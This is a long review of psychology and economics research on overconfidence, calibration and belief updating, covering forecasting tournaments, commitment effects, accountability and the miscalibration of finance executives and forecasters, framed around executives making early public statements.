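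Early evidence is especially likely to mislead in this way because small samples are more often lopsided. With reports of this quality, the first five will split at least four to one about 42% of the time, while forty reports will split that unevenly less than 1% of the time. Someone who judges after five reports will often find that nearly all of them agree, even when a larger sample would be quite mixed.

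Griffin and Tversky found a similar pattern in judgements of people. Participants predicted how they and someone they had met briefly would each choose in a series of games where players could cooperate with each other or take advantage. They were clearly overconfident in their predictions about the other person and slightly underconfident in those about themselves. Tversky attributes this to their having formed a definite impression of the other person from very little knowledge, while knowing a great deal about themselves.

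### Not noticing what is missing

People can also weigh the facts they have sensibly and still go wrong because they are missing others. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 Americans an article about a fictitious school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. All three groups of readers saw the same neutral fact, but the arguments differed. One group read three arguments for merging and three for staying separate, a second read only the three for merging, and a third read only the three for staying separate.

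People who had read one side felt just as well informed as those who had read both, and just as competent to decide. They were also more confident that their recommendation was the best, averaging 71 on a 100-point scale, compared with 65 for those who had read both sides. About 88% of those who read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of those who read both sides and about 23% of those who read only the case against. Each group expected most other people to agree with its choice.

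The participants understandably felt well informed, since nobody had told them that the article left anything out. Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people outside the laboratory often cannot tell what they are missing either. A sensible reader who took the article to be balanced would also be more confident, because three arguments to none is a clearer case than three to three. The participants' mistake was to treat the article as a fair sample of the arguments, and an executive who hears about a dispute from one party's post could easily do the same.

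The researchers had expected first impressions to persist, so they showed half of the one-sided readers the missing arguments. About two-thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that the groups' overall support for merging became similar to that of people who had read all the arguments at once. Average confidence fell from 71 to 67. These readers had no previous opinion about the school and had told only the researchers what they thought, so changing their minds was easy. Someone who has already taken a public position may find it harder.

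### When more information adds confidence but little accuracy

Waiting for the rest of the facts helped in the school experiment because the missing facts supported the other side. When the extra facts mostly support the same side as the first ones, waiting may do little except make people more confident.

Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that confidence rose more than accuracy as people received more information. In one study, which the psychologist Art Markman describes on The Health Care Blog, college football experts predicted the winners of games from statistics about unnamed teams. They began with six statistics per team and received six more at a time until they had 30. Their accuracy rose from 63% to 67%, while their confidence rose from 68% to 79%, so their overconfidence grew from five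 percentage points to twelve.

Tsai and colleagues suggest that people fail to allow for their limited ability to use extra information. Markman adds that having more facts gives people more freedom to pick those that fit the story they already favour. Overlap between the facts may also contribute, because people become too sure when they count overlapping facts as separate evidence. For example, a team that gains many yards probably also scores many points, so the thirtieth statistic may add little to the first six.

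Extra information can even reduce accuracy. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, had people predict professional basketball games from the teams' win records and half-time scores, and also told half of them the teams' names. Fans who knew the names were more confident but less accurate, because they relied less on the statistics and tended to back familiar teams against the odds. When fans bet real money, those who knew the names earned less but still believed the names had helped them.

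An older experiment suggests the opposite. Peterson and Pitz (1986), in *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the true values of a set of quantities. The ranges were too narrow, as usual, but as people received more information, their predictions became more accurate, their ranges widened and their overconfidence fell. People with less information made more extreme estimates and were surer of them.

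Part of the clash probably comes from how the researchers measured confidence. Someone choosing a winner can count each new fact on that team's side as another reason to be confident, but giving a range for a quantity means thinking about how high or low it might be, and facts that point to different values are a reason to widen the range. As the first section explained, the two formats often give different results even with the same amount of information.

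The usefulness of the information also matters, because overconfidence can shrink when new facts improve accuracy a lot, even if confidence rises too. Peterson and Pitz's participants made better predictions as they learned more, whereas the football experts improved by only four points. Neither explanation is certain, because the experiments differed in several ways at once. But the results suggest that anyone deciding whether to wait for more information could ask whether it is likely to be new or only to repeat what she already has.

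### Who keeps looking, and does it help?

In the experiments so far, the researchers mostly decided how much evidence people would see, but in ordinary life people decide for themselves, and some stop looking much sooner than others. Psychologists have linked this difference to actively open-minded thinking, a style of reasoning that includes considering other people's opinions and evidence that contradicts a favoured belief, and spending enough time on a problem. They measure it with a questionnaire, asking people, for example, whether changing one's mind is a sign of weakness.

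In one online experiment, 183 people saw pictures of scattered objects for four seconds at a time and had to say which kind of object was most common. They could look as many times as they liked, and averaged between five and six. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking looked more often and were more accurate. Enjoyment of hard thinking, perseverance and a desire for the best option did not predict accuracy.

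The researchers then fixed the number of looks for another 220 people, and open-minded people no longer did better. This suggests that they had done better before because they gathered more evidence, not because they used the same evidence better. The test was limited, though, because participants had no favourite belief about the number of squares on a screen and so had little need for open-mindedness once they had seen the picture. People who got eight looks also did no better than people who got five.

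In a third experiment, 200 people predicted the winners of ten real American football games from a past season and could request up to ten facts about each game. On average, they requested about two facts per game, got 56.5% of the games right and were 70.6% confident. Open-minded participants again requested more facts. People who requested more facts were more accurate on the six games won by the team with the better record, but less accurate on the four upsets, because the facts mostly pointed to the losing team.

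Nobody could know in advance which games would be upsets, so looking for extra facts wasn't a mistake just because they sometimes misled people. But the facts had limited value that week. Always picking the team with the better record would have got six games right, only slightly more than the average of 5.65. People who keep looking will usually do better than those who stop early if the facts they find are informative, but they still need to match their confidence to how predictable the outcome is.

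### Do the results apply to executives?

Most participants in these experiments took part online for a few dollars, and many had no special knowledge of the task. The experiments did not study executives making public statements. Higher stakes and more experience might improve judgement.

Having real money at stake did not prevent these errors. Prices in the betting and options markets showed the same pattern as the card game, and knowing the team names cost basketball fans money. Experience had mixed effects. Practice reduced the errors in the card game, but the basketball fans, despite knowing the sport, were even less sensitive to the strength of evidence than the card players. The football experts in Tsai and colleagues' study also became overconfident.

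The direction of these errors probably carries over to executives better than their size does. People switched from overreaction to underreaction at a diagnosticity of 64% in the first card experiment and 68% in a second. The formula fitted to the basketball fans' data gives a switching point of about 55%. There is no reason to expect any of these figures to hold for an executive reading about a rival's product.

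Executives also have options that the participants lacked. They can pay for better information and ask colleagues what they have missed. Most importantly, they can decline to comment, whereas the experiments required everyone to answer. Their public statements could therefore be more reliable than the experimental results suggest if they speak mainly when they have good evidence. They could be less reliable if executives speak mainly when they feel sure, because the public will then hear disproportionately from those whom thin evidence has made too certain.

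## What does an early public statement do to the speaker's later judgement?

People who have stated an opinion tend to give too little weight to later evidence. This commitment effect is a particular problem for anyone who speaks early, because most of the evidence is still to come. But the effect isn't inevitable. Participants in forecasting tournaments also state their views early, and the best of them change their estimates often.

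### The bowl of peas

In *Preferences for Consistency*, Falk and Zimmermann (2011) asked 54 people, mostly students in Bonn, to estimate the number of peas in a bowl that held 3,000. Participants could earn up to €10 for accuracy. One group wrote down an estimate, which an experimenter came round to record. The other group looked at the bowl for about as long but wrote nothing. Everyone then unexpectedly received a sheet saying that an earlier group's average estimate was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth.

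Of the 28 people who had already given an estimate, 23 could have improved it by switching to 2,615. Yet only about 28% of the whole group finished within 300 of that figure, compared with 54% of those who had written nothing. Those who changed their estimates moved in the right direction, but many stayed at or near their first number. On average, the 28 people's final estimates were 512 peas further from the truth than the other group's, an error that cost about €1.70.

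People who had to write down a first estimate finished further from the truth. This counts against one explanation Falk and Zimmermann considered, that these people had looked harder and so had better reason to trust themselves. Another possibility is that people who had not settled on a number adopted the one on the sheet because they had none of their own to give up. *Information Processing and Commitment* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2018), a later study, again found that writing down a first estimate made final beliefs substantially less accurate, and concluded that an internal desire to act consistently explains the effect well. If so, a speaker could become stuck on an early opinion even if nobody else remembers it.

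Even a casual remark may influence a later decision. In another of the 2011 experiments, 64 people received €15 and could give some of it to charity. Half of them had just filled in a survey that asked, among many other things, how much they would give in such a situation. Their answers averaged €4.27, and they then gave an average of €5.38, while people who had not seen the question gave €7.63. About two-thirds of those who had been asked gave exactly the amount they had named, although nobody reminded them of it.

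Answering one question can also affect how people answer another. Falk and Zimmermann asked 48 students whether a particular murderer should stay in prison for life, and 92% agreed. They asked 47 others first whether everyone deserves a second chance, and 68% of that group then agreed that the murderer should stay in prison for life. The first question may simply have reminded people of the case for mercy, so this is weaker evidence that people want to be consistent.

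Commitment also affects which evidence people look for. In Jonas et al. (2001), *Confirmation Bias in Sequential Information Search After Preliminary Decisions*, people who had made a preliminary decision and could then choose what to read preferred information that supported their decision. The preference was stronger when the information came one piece at a time, apparently because this kept their attention on the decision. News stories also usually develop piece by piece.

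### Why people want to look consistent

Falk and Zimmermann (2011) argue that people want to be consistent partly because it affects their reputation. In their model, some people know the right answer and never need to change it, while others rely on imperfect information and sometimes do. Observers cannot tell the two apart in advance, so a person who changes her answer reveals that she did not know the right one.

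Suppose an executive announces that her company's software caused an outage, based on one report that is right 60% of the time. She then receives a better report, right 80% of the time, that the supplier was at fault. If the two causes were equally likely to begin with, the odds that software was the cause are now 1.5 to 4, or a 27% chance. Switching would raise her chance of being right from 27% to 73%, a gain of about 0.45 if being right is worth 1.

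Suppose a share α of executives really know the answer, and an executive would suffer harm β if everyone were sure that she did not. If all executives stick to their first answers, observers give one who sticks a probability α of being an expert and one who switches a probability of zero. Sticking therefore protects αβ worth of reputation. If half of executives really know, she will stick whenever β is above about 0.91, which is roughly when looking like a guesser would be as bad for her as being wrong.

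To test whether observers reward consistency, Falk and Zimmermann showed 64 "agents" two texts for a minute each and had them estimate how often the letter e appeared in each one. The agents knew the number was the same in both. Each of 32 "principals" then chose one of two agents to do a third, similar task, and earned more if that agent did it accurately. The principals saw only the gap between each agent's two estimates, and 75% chose the agent with the smaller gap.

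The agents had known about this choice from the start and stood to earn €10 if selected. Their two estimates differed by 17 on average, compared with 54 among 72 people who did the same task without principals. In that group, people whose estimates were closer together were also more accurate, so the principals' rule was reasonable in itself. Among the agents, however, the link between consistency and accuracy was not statistically detectable. An agent could look consistent by giving nearly the same number twice, even if the first was far off.

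*Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2017), the published version of this study, emphasizes that skilled people tend to be more consistent. Observers can therefore use consistency as a sign of skill, but it becomes less reliable when speakers know that others are judging them by it, as executives usually do.

The right answer in these experiments also stayed the same. Falk and Zimmermann point out that when circumstances have clearly changed, sticking to an old view can look rigid or even stupid, which is why politicians work hard to explain what has changed. An executive revising a sales forecast can often point to such a change, but one who blamed the wrong company for an outage cannot, because the cause of the outage has not changed.

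### Having to justify oneself

People who make public claims may have to defend them, and expecting this can improve their judgement if they expect it before they see the evidence. Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, showed people how real test-takers had answered 16 items in a personality test and asked them to predict the same test-takers' answers to 16 more. Some learned before seeing the first answers that they would have to justify their predictions, some learned only afterwards, and some answered anonymously. Those who knew beforehand predicted more accurately than the other two groups, and their confidence better matched their accuracy.

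Taking a position first can reverse the benefit. In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others wrote them afterwards. Some answered confidentially, while the rest expected to justify their positions to another participant. Trained scorers rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7, giving low ratings for considering only one side and higher ratings for recognizing competing considerations and connecting them.

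| Whom participants expected to face | Complexity of thoughts written before taking a position | Complexity of thoughts written after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views they did not know | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to face someone whose views they didn't know, they became more balanced if they had not yet taken a position and more one-sided if they had. The benefit was smaller when they knew the listener's politics. People who had time to think first then tended to express more liberal views to a liberal and more conservative ones to a conservative. An executive with a large following often has a good idea of what her followers want to hear, so expecting to face them may do little to make her more self-critical.

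In Tetlock and colleagues' study, taking a position did not simplify the thoughts of people who answered confidentially. This is in some tension with Falk and Zimmermann's finding that an internal desire for consistency is enough. But Tetlock's participants received no new evidence, so the study tested how they thought about their positions, not whether they would abandon them. It also found some sign of private self-justification. In a mostly liberal group, people answering confidentially listed an average of 2.26 liberal thoughts per issue after taking a position, compared with 1.75 before.

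Complex thinking isn't always accurate. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, had people make predictions, such as a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week. Adding irrelevant facts, such as how often he played tennis, made the predictions less extreme, and the effect was larger among people who expected to have to justify their predictions. Those people used more of the information but were no better at telling which parts of it were useful.

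Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when having to answer to others reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people respect their audience, do not know its views and do not feel pressure to justify what they have already said. An executive facing criticism of last week's post is under that pressure.

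### How good forecasters change their minds

Between 2011 and 2015, a US intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probability of world events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. They could change their forecasts at any time until the answer was known. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analysed how 515 of them changed their forecasts on 481 questions.

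The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, the original and one revision, and the revision changed the forecast by 20 percentage points. The more accurate forecasters tended to revise more often and by less. Superforecasters, whom the organizers picked from the top 2% each season, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time. They were working in teams by then, which may have helped. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate than others.

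Forecasters who revised their forecasts frequently started out no more accurate than others but finished more accurate. Those who made small revisions also did well, largely because their first forecasts were good and needed less correction. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated the results as if every revision had been 20% to 30% larger, the final forecasts improved by only 0.3%, so the revisions were about the right size on average.

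Small revisions are therefore partly a sign of a good first estimate, and they are not always the right response to new evidence. Someone who began at 95% and then sees strong contrary evidence should make a large change. If they move only to 90%, the commitment effect could again be the reason.

Good revision habits seem to be teachable. The organizers randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of training on base rates, combining sources of information and responding to news. The training improved their accuracy by about 8% to 10%. The researchers report in Scientific American that trained forecasters also changed their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts.

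The tournament does not prove that its participants escaped the commitment effect, because it had no comparison group that saw the same news without making a first forecast. But its scoring system gave them a reason to resist the effect, because it scored each forecast every day until the forecaster changed it. Suppose a forecaster has said 80% and then learns something that lowers her estimate to 50%. On the scale used in the first section, where lower is better, her expected Brier score is 0.34 for each day she keeps the old number, compared with 0.25 if she changes it.

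Holding people accountable for results may have worked better in the tournament than earlier research had suggested because all the forecasters could easily retreat from a bad forecast by entering a new number whenever they liked. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, describe a concern that people judged on results will defend a bad forecast more and more strongly if they cannot retreat from it, for example by insisting that they were right but "just off on timing". Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested different kinds of accountability on more than a thousand forecasters over ten months. Those accountable for their accuracy did better than those accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time. Both groups did better than people who were accountable for neither.

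### When writing a prediction down helps

Committing to a prediction can make people more willing to change their minds. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) gave people difficult anagrams and asked them to report how well they expected to do, either before or after the task. Those who made their predictions beforehand were further from their actual results, and revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more, than those who reported afterwards.

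The probable reason is that people who report a prediction afterwards adjust it, perhaps without noticing, to fit what happened, and so see little to learn from. Predictions made in advance differ more from the result, so the result still surprises people. Ebersole found that the extra revision reflected this larger difference, and not faulty memory of how people had first rated their ability.

Before learning the results of new scientific studies, people in a final study committed to a judgement of how good the evidence was. Their judgements then no longer depended on their initial beliefs, and they revised those beliefs more. The commitment made it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result by finding fault with the study.

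This contradicts the pea experiment less than it seems to. The anagram task gave people a definite result to compare with their predictions, while the pea estimators received only another group's average, which they could disregard without admitting they were wrong. A written prediction may therefore make people more stubborn while the evidence is open to argument, and more willing to learn once a clear result arrives. No experiment here followed the same people through both stages, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile the findings.

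### Which features of a public statement do the harm?

The most direct evidence is about the effect of an audience. Falk and Zimmermann's agents made their estimates consistent when others were going to choose between the agents, and Tetlock's participants became more one-sided when they had to defend a position they had already taken. Audiences may also reward confidence for other reasons, which would add to the pressure. But if people also want to be consistent for their own sake, a more forgiving audience would probably solve only part of the problem.

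The lack of a regular occasion to revise probably matters too. A single opportunity isn't enough, since many of the pea estimators made little use of theirs. Tournament forecasters knew from the beginning that they could revise, and their scores suffered if they left an outdated forecast in place. Someone who posts on social media never has to return to the post. If she does, it may well be because someone has accused her of being wrong, which makes it harder to think open-mindedly.

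The evidence about leaving out a probability is less direct, because none of these experiments compared the same claim with and without one. People can still stick to a number once they have given it, as the pea estimators did. But a speaker who gives a probability can lower it from 80% to 70% without saying that she was wrong, whereas a speaker who says "the supplier caused it" must either stand by the claim or withdraw it.

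An executive who has to comment during an outage could say she thinks there is a 60% chance her company's software is to blame, and that she will give a new estimate when the supplier's logs arrive on Thursday. If the logs contain evidence that the supplier was at fault, she can change her mind and still do what she said she would.

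## How well calibrated are executives and professional forecasters, and do they learn?

Finance chiefs of American companies are badly calibrated about the stock market and improve very little with practice. Economists who forecast for a living are also overconfident, at least about events more than a year away. Researchers have thousands of numerical forecasts from both groups, but no similar collection from technology founders.

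### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Duke University surveys senior finance executives, most of them chief financial officers (CFOs), every quarter. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) uses 13,346 forecasts of the S&P 500's return over the following year, collected in these surveys between June 2001 and March 2011. Each respondent gave an expected return and two figures that form an 80% range: a low one that the actual return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high one that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The researchers asked about the S&P 500 partly because CFOs have little private information about it, which makes their answers easier to compare.

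The CFOs' ranges contained the actual return only 36.3% of the time. The ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, and only 3.4% were wider than the 42.2 points spanned by the middle 80% of past one-year returns. Even in the calmest quarters, the ranges contained the return just 59% of the time. CFOs were worst calibrated in turbulent markets, when they lowered the bottom of their ranges but not by enough.

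This evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts, because everyone who answers in a given quarter is predicting the same return. Ten years of surveys cover only about ten separate years of the market, including the crash of 2008. None of the 280 CFOs surveyed in the first quarter of that year gave a range that contained the next year's return. But *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) added surveys up to 2017, and the hit rate in the new surveys was even lower, at 24%, so the crash cannot be the whole explanation for the low hit rate.

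In the extended data, CFOs expected an average return of 5.0%, which matched the market's actual average, so they were not generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. But they underestimated how much returns vary. The standard deviation of yearly returns, which measures how far they typically fall from their average, was 17.1 percentage points, while the CFOs' ranges implied only 5.5. If returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 17.1 points, a range of 14.3 points (the average in the extended data) will contain the outcome about 32% of the time, even if it is centred on the true average. The narrowness of the CFOs' ranges is therefore enough to explain their overall hit rate of 31.5%.

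Usually only 5% to 8% of the executives invited to each survey replied, and those who did may have been unusually confident. However, Ben-David and colleagues cite a study of Japanese chief executives, based on 50 years of surveys, that found similar miscalibration.

CFOs also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own companies' projects. In a summary for CEPR, a European network of economists, the researchers report that these ranges implied a standard deviation of 5.3%, compared with 36.5% for the return on invested capital of US public companies from 2001 to 2007. The comparison is rough because a project's return over its whole life averages good years with bad ones, so it should vary less than a company's return in a single year. The researchers also didn't check the ranges against the projects' actual returns. But a sevenfold difference leaves a lot of room for error, and the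 CFOs who gave the narrowest ranges for the market tended to give narrow ranges for their projects too.

### Do finance chiefs learn from their misses?

In 4,643 cases, Boutros and colleagues had a CFO's forecast range, the actual return, and the same CFO's new forecast a year after the first. The actual return fell outside the original range in about 70% of these cases.

CFOs whose ranges had missed the market return widened them by about 2.0 points, from an average of 12.3. Those whose ranges had contained the return narrowed them by about 5.6 points. These estimates allow for differences between individuals and between survey dates. The first group needed ranges about 40.6 points wide to match the market's history, so their ranges were still about 26 points too narrow. If returns follow a bell curve, widening a range from 12.3 to 14.3 points raises its chance of containing the return from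 about 28% to about 32%.

Even this may overstate how much they learned, because of regression to the mean. An unusually narrow range is more likely to miss, and the person who gave it will probably give a wider one the next year anyway.

The CFOs who gave the narrowest ranges, and so most needed to learn, learned the least from their misses. Those who began with ranges of 10 points or less widened them by only 0.3 points after a miss, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, while those who began with ranges above 20 points widened them by 7.4 points. CFOs also responded less to misses as they made more forecasts. They widened their ranges by about 3.0 points after missing on their first forecast, but by the ninth forecast a miss no longer had an effect.

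Boutros and colleagues show that this pattern could arise even if CFOs revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. In their model, a CFO who starts out convinced that the market varies little needs many surprising years to change her mind. Each year of experience also makes her surer of her current view, so she learns less from the next surprise. The model could explain why the error persists, but it does not justify the original belief, since anyone can look up decades of market returns.

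CFOs also received enough feedback to notice that their ranges were too narrow, if they kept track of their forecasts. Someone whose 80% ranges were right 80% of the time would miss three years in a row less than 1% of the time. At the CFOs' actual hit rate, about a third of them would.

### Economists who forecast for a living

Professional forecasters have more practice than CFOs and depend more on being accurate. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs, economists assign probabilities to preset ranges, such as growth of 1% to 2% or 2% to 3%. Campbell and Moore (2024) studied 16,559 of these forecasts, made since 1968. According to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024), the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds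 of the time. Campbell and Moore found that the forecasters, like the CFOs, showed little general optimism. More experienced forecasters were right more often but also more confident, so experience did not eliminate their overconfidence.

These averages combine near-term and longer-term forecasts. In Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024), Marco Del Negro of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York describes an analysis that separates them, using data from the same survey from 1982 to 2022. For each forecast of growth or inflation, he and two co-authors divided the squared error by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) implied by the forecaster's own probabilities. For well-calibrated forecasters, this ratio should average one.

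For forecasts one to two years ahead, the ratio of the economists' actual error variance to the variance they expected was between two and four. If errors follow a bell curve, their 80% ranges would contain the truth between 48% and 64% of the time. The CFOs did considerably worse, since squaring their standard deviations of 17.1 and 5.5 gives a ratio of almost ten. For forecasts less than a year ahead, the economists' ratio was below one, so they were more accurate than they thought. But the estimates for distant forecasts are imprecise. Only those for growth more than six quarters ahead were clearly above one, and the margin of error for inflation always included one.

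This pattern resembles the one in the card experiments, where people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. Economists have little evidence when they forecast two years ahead. By the last quarter of the year they are forecasting, they have figures for much of it, but they are less confident than those figures justify. Del Negro mentions another possible explanation for the long-range overconfidence, that distant forecasts depend more on each economist's own assumptions about how the economy works.

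The economists' excessive caution about the near future seems hard to reconcile with the large gap Campbell and Moore found overall, perhaps partly because the two studies measured different things. Someone can put too much probability on both her favourite range and very distant ones, which would make her look overconfident by Campbell and Moore's measure and cautious by the other. The caution is probably real, however. Clements (2025), in *Inconsistent survey histograms and point forecasts revisited*, notes that earlier research also found it in US forecasts for the current year and in the inflation forecasts of four central banks, including the Bank of England.

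Clements also reports that economists' probabilities in the survey sometimes conflict with their single-figure forecasts of the same quantity, and that when they do, the probabilities are usually less accurate. He tested whether this was because forecasters updated their probabilities less often than their single-figure forecasts, but the evidence did not support that. Some of the apparent miscalibration may come from the difficulty of expressing a view as a set of probabilities.

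Forecasters seem to trust what they alone know or believe too much. In *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, Adam, Kuang and Xie separated the part of each forecast revision that public information could explain from the part it could not. Forecasters overreacted at almost all horizons to whatever lay behind the second part, and they also stayed too close to their previous views. Executives might be especially prone to this overreaction because they know a great deal about their companies that outsiders don't.

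Professionals outside economics can be overconfident too. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes a survey in which both groups gave four ranges, each meant to have a 75% chance of containing the outcome. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell within the experts' ranges, mainly because infections and deaths were higher than most experts expected. This is a small sample, since all four outcomes depended on one pandemic. Laypeople, including those who were good with numbers, were less accurate and more overconfident than the experts.

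### Managers who know their own records

A low hit rate does not prove that someone reasoned badly. Huffman and colleagues' study of store managers is a useful test of reasoning because the researchers could see the past rankings that the managers should have based their predictions on.

The managers had good reason to know their records. Their quarterly bonus was typically worth about 22% of their base salary, and they discussed each ranking with a senior manager. The researchers offered them about $22 for correctly predicting which fifth of the ranking they would finish in. A third predicted the top fifth, and only about 10% predicted the bottom fifth. 47% predicted a better result than they achieved, and 17% predicted a worse one.

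Huffman and colleagues ran a statistical test that used only predictions and outcomes, and it could not rule out that every manager had reasoned correctly from private information. The comparison with past rankings is stronger evidence of irrationality, because overconfident managers outnumbered underconfident ones by more than two to one. It used each manager's previous eight quarters, and only 77 managers had long enough records, but a version that needed just three gave similar results.

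A manager might still know something that her record doesn't show, such as that she has just hired an excellent assistant. The researchers therefore built a model in which managers could have whatever private information best explained their predictions. The model required implausible information and still did not fit the data. Managers with more than two years in the job were also no more accurate than newer ones, predicting correctly 35.2% of the time compared with 35.7%.

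Faulty memory may be part of the reason. Huffman and colleagues also paid managers to recall their rank in a tournament whose results they had received about two months earlier. Those who had done very well remembered accurately, but the others made substantial errors, mostly in their own favour. Managers with flattering memories were more likely to make overconfident predictions. This suggests that frequent, clear feedback is not enough if people misremember it. The study does not prove that the memories caused the overconfidence, because a wish to think well of oneself could produce both.

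### What improves calibration?

Weather forecasters are the standard example of well-calibrated experts. Boutros and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who attributed this calibration to frequent feedback. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow soon learns whether it rained and can make hundreds of similar forecasts in a year, while a CFO who predicts the market's return over the next year has to wait a year for the result. Weather forecasters may also find it easier than store managers to accept feedback, since they have little reason to take a wet day as a judgement of their worth.

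Good calibration is possible on less repetitive questions too. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from the tournament described in the previous section. On average, the forecasters were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time. The organizers had randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams, with or without the hour of training, which included a warning about overconfidence and a practice test with feedback.

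| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

(The last column differs slightly from the gap between the other two because of rounding.)

Training roughly halved the overconfidence of people who worked alone, mostly by making them less confident, and the benefit lasted all year. Working in teams helped mainly by making people more accurate. But even untrained people working alone were overconfident by only 4.3 points, so training and teamwork cannot explain most of the difference between these forecasters and the CFOs.

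Some of that difference probably comes from the questions, most of which had two possible answers. That format tends to reveal less overconfidence than asking for ranges. The tournament also required people to put a probability on every outcome and published rankings of their scores. The volunteers, many of whom spent hours each week on their forecasts, may also have been unusually careful. Everyone in the study forecast under these conditions, so the study cannot show how much each one mattered.

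Practice alone did little to improve calibration. Forecasters with three years in the tournament were about as well calibrated as those with one. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not reliably more accurate or better calibrated.

Forecasts made with more than 95% confidence were generally no more accurate than those made with 86% to 95%, and they were especially inaccurate when people made them soon after a question opened. Forecasts made with complete certainty came true 84% of the time, compared with 90% for those made with 95% confidence. Regression to the mean can explain why very confident forecasts come true less often than their stated probability implies, but not normally why they come true less often than more cautious ones. Moore and colleagues suggest that some people were gambling in the hope of an excellent score.

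Changing how one asks for a range can also help. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were that the range contained the truth. Ranges at the 80% level contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident, but much less so than in previous studies and far better than the CFOs' 36%. The order may matter because people find it easier to judge how reliable a given range is than to produce a range for a given level of confidence.

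Discussion with other experts may have a similar effect. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, ecologists assessing risks to New Zealand bays gave wider ranges after a group workshop than before it. The same people answered both times, so answering again might also have widened their ranges. Wider ranges are an improvement only if they contain the truth more often and are still narrow enough to be useful.

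### From market returns to technology

Technology founders may be better calibrated than CFOs. A CFO has no influence over the S&P 500 and no special knowledge of where it is going, whereas a founder can see her engineers' progress and move people to a project that is running late. The survey question was also outside the CFOs' main job, and they may not have thought about it for long.

On the other hand, CFOs also gave narrow ranges for their own projects, despite their inside knowledge and influence. When forecasting the stock market, they could look up how much it had varied since 1950. Founders often lack such a long record of comparable cases, and they have none for a kind of product that does not yet exist. The research therefore gives some reason to expect founders to be overconfident about distant developments, but it cannot show by how much.

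A founder could also be better calibrated on some kinds of forecast than on others. If she estimates every week which features her engineers will finish by Friday, she gets feedback almost as quickly as a weather forecaster and could become good at these estimates. This would give her little practice at predicting what a technology will be able to do in five years, since she might see the results of only a few such forecasts in her career.

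Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studies expert judgement, writes in Issues in Science and Technology that no one can tell whether a group of experts is well calibrated, like weather forecasters, or overconfident, like the political experts Tetlock studied, unless the experts state their confidence explicitly and someone compares it with what happens. A founder could do this privately by writing down a probability and a deadline for each forecast, which would also stop her from remembering her record as better than it was.

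## Do fast or overconfident leaders make better strategic decisions?

A badly calibrated executive can still run a successful company. Overconfidence might even help her by leading her to take worthwhile risks that others would refuse, and deciding quickly might help too. Researchers have linked overconfident chief executives to worse acquisitions but also to more patents. Companies that decide quickly do slightly better on average than slower ones, though in the best-known study "quickly" meant within four months.

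### Stock options as a measure of overconfidence

Confidence is hard to measure outside surveys, so economists often infer it from what chief executives do with their own money. *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) classified chief executives as overconfident if they persistently failed to reduce their personal exposure to their company's risks. The most common version of this measure uses stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price until a set date. A chief executive counts as overconfident if she keeps an option into its final year even though the share price is at least 40% above the fixed price.

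Suppose she can buy shares at $50 and they trade at $70. She could make $20 a share today. If she waits and the price falls by 20%, to $56, her profit falls by 70%, to $6. Her job and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious person would normally take the profit early and invest it elsewhere. Keeping the option suggests she expects the shares to keep rising. That expectation is closer to overestimation than to the overprecision that the surveys of finance chiefs measured.

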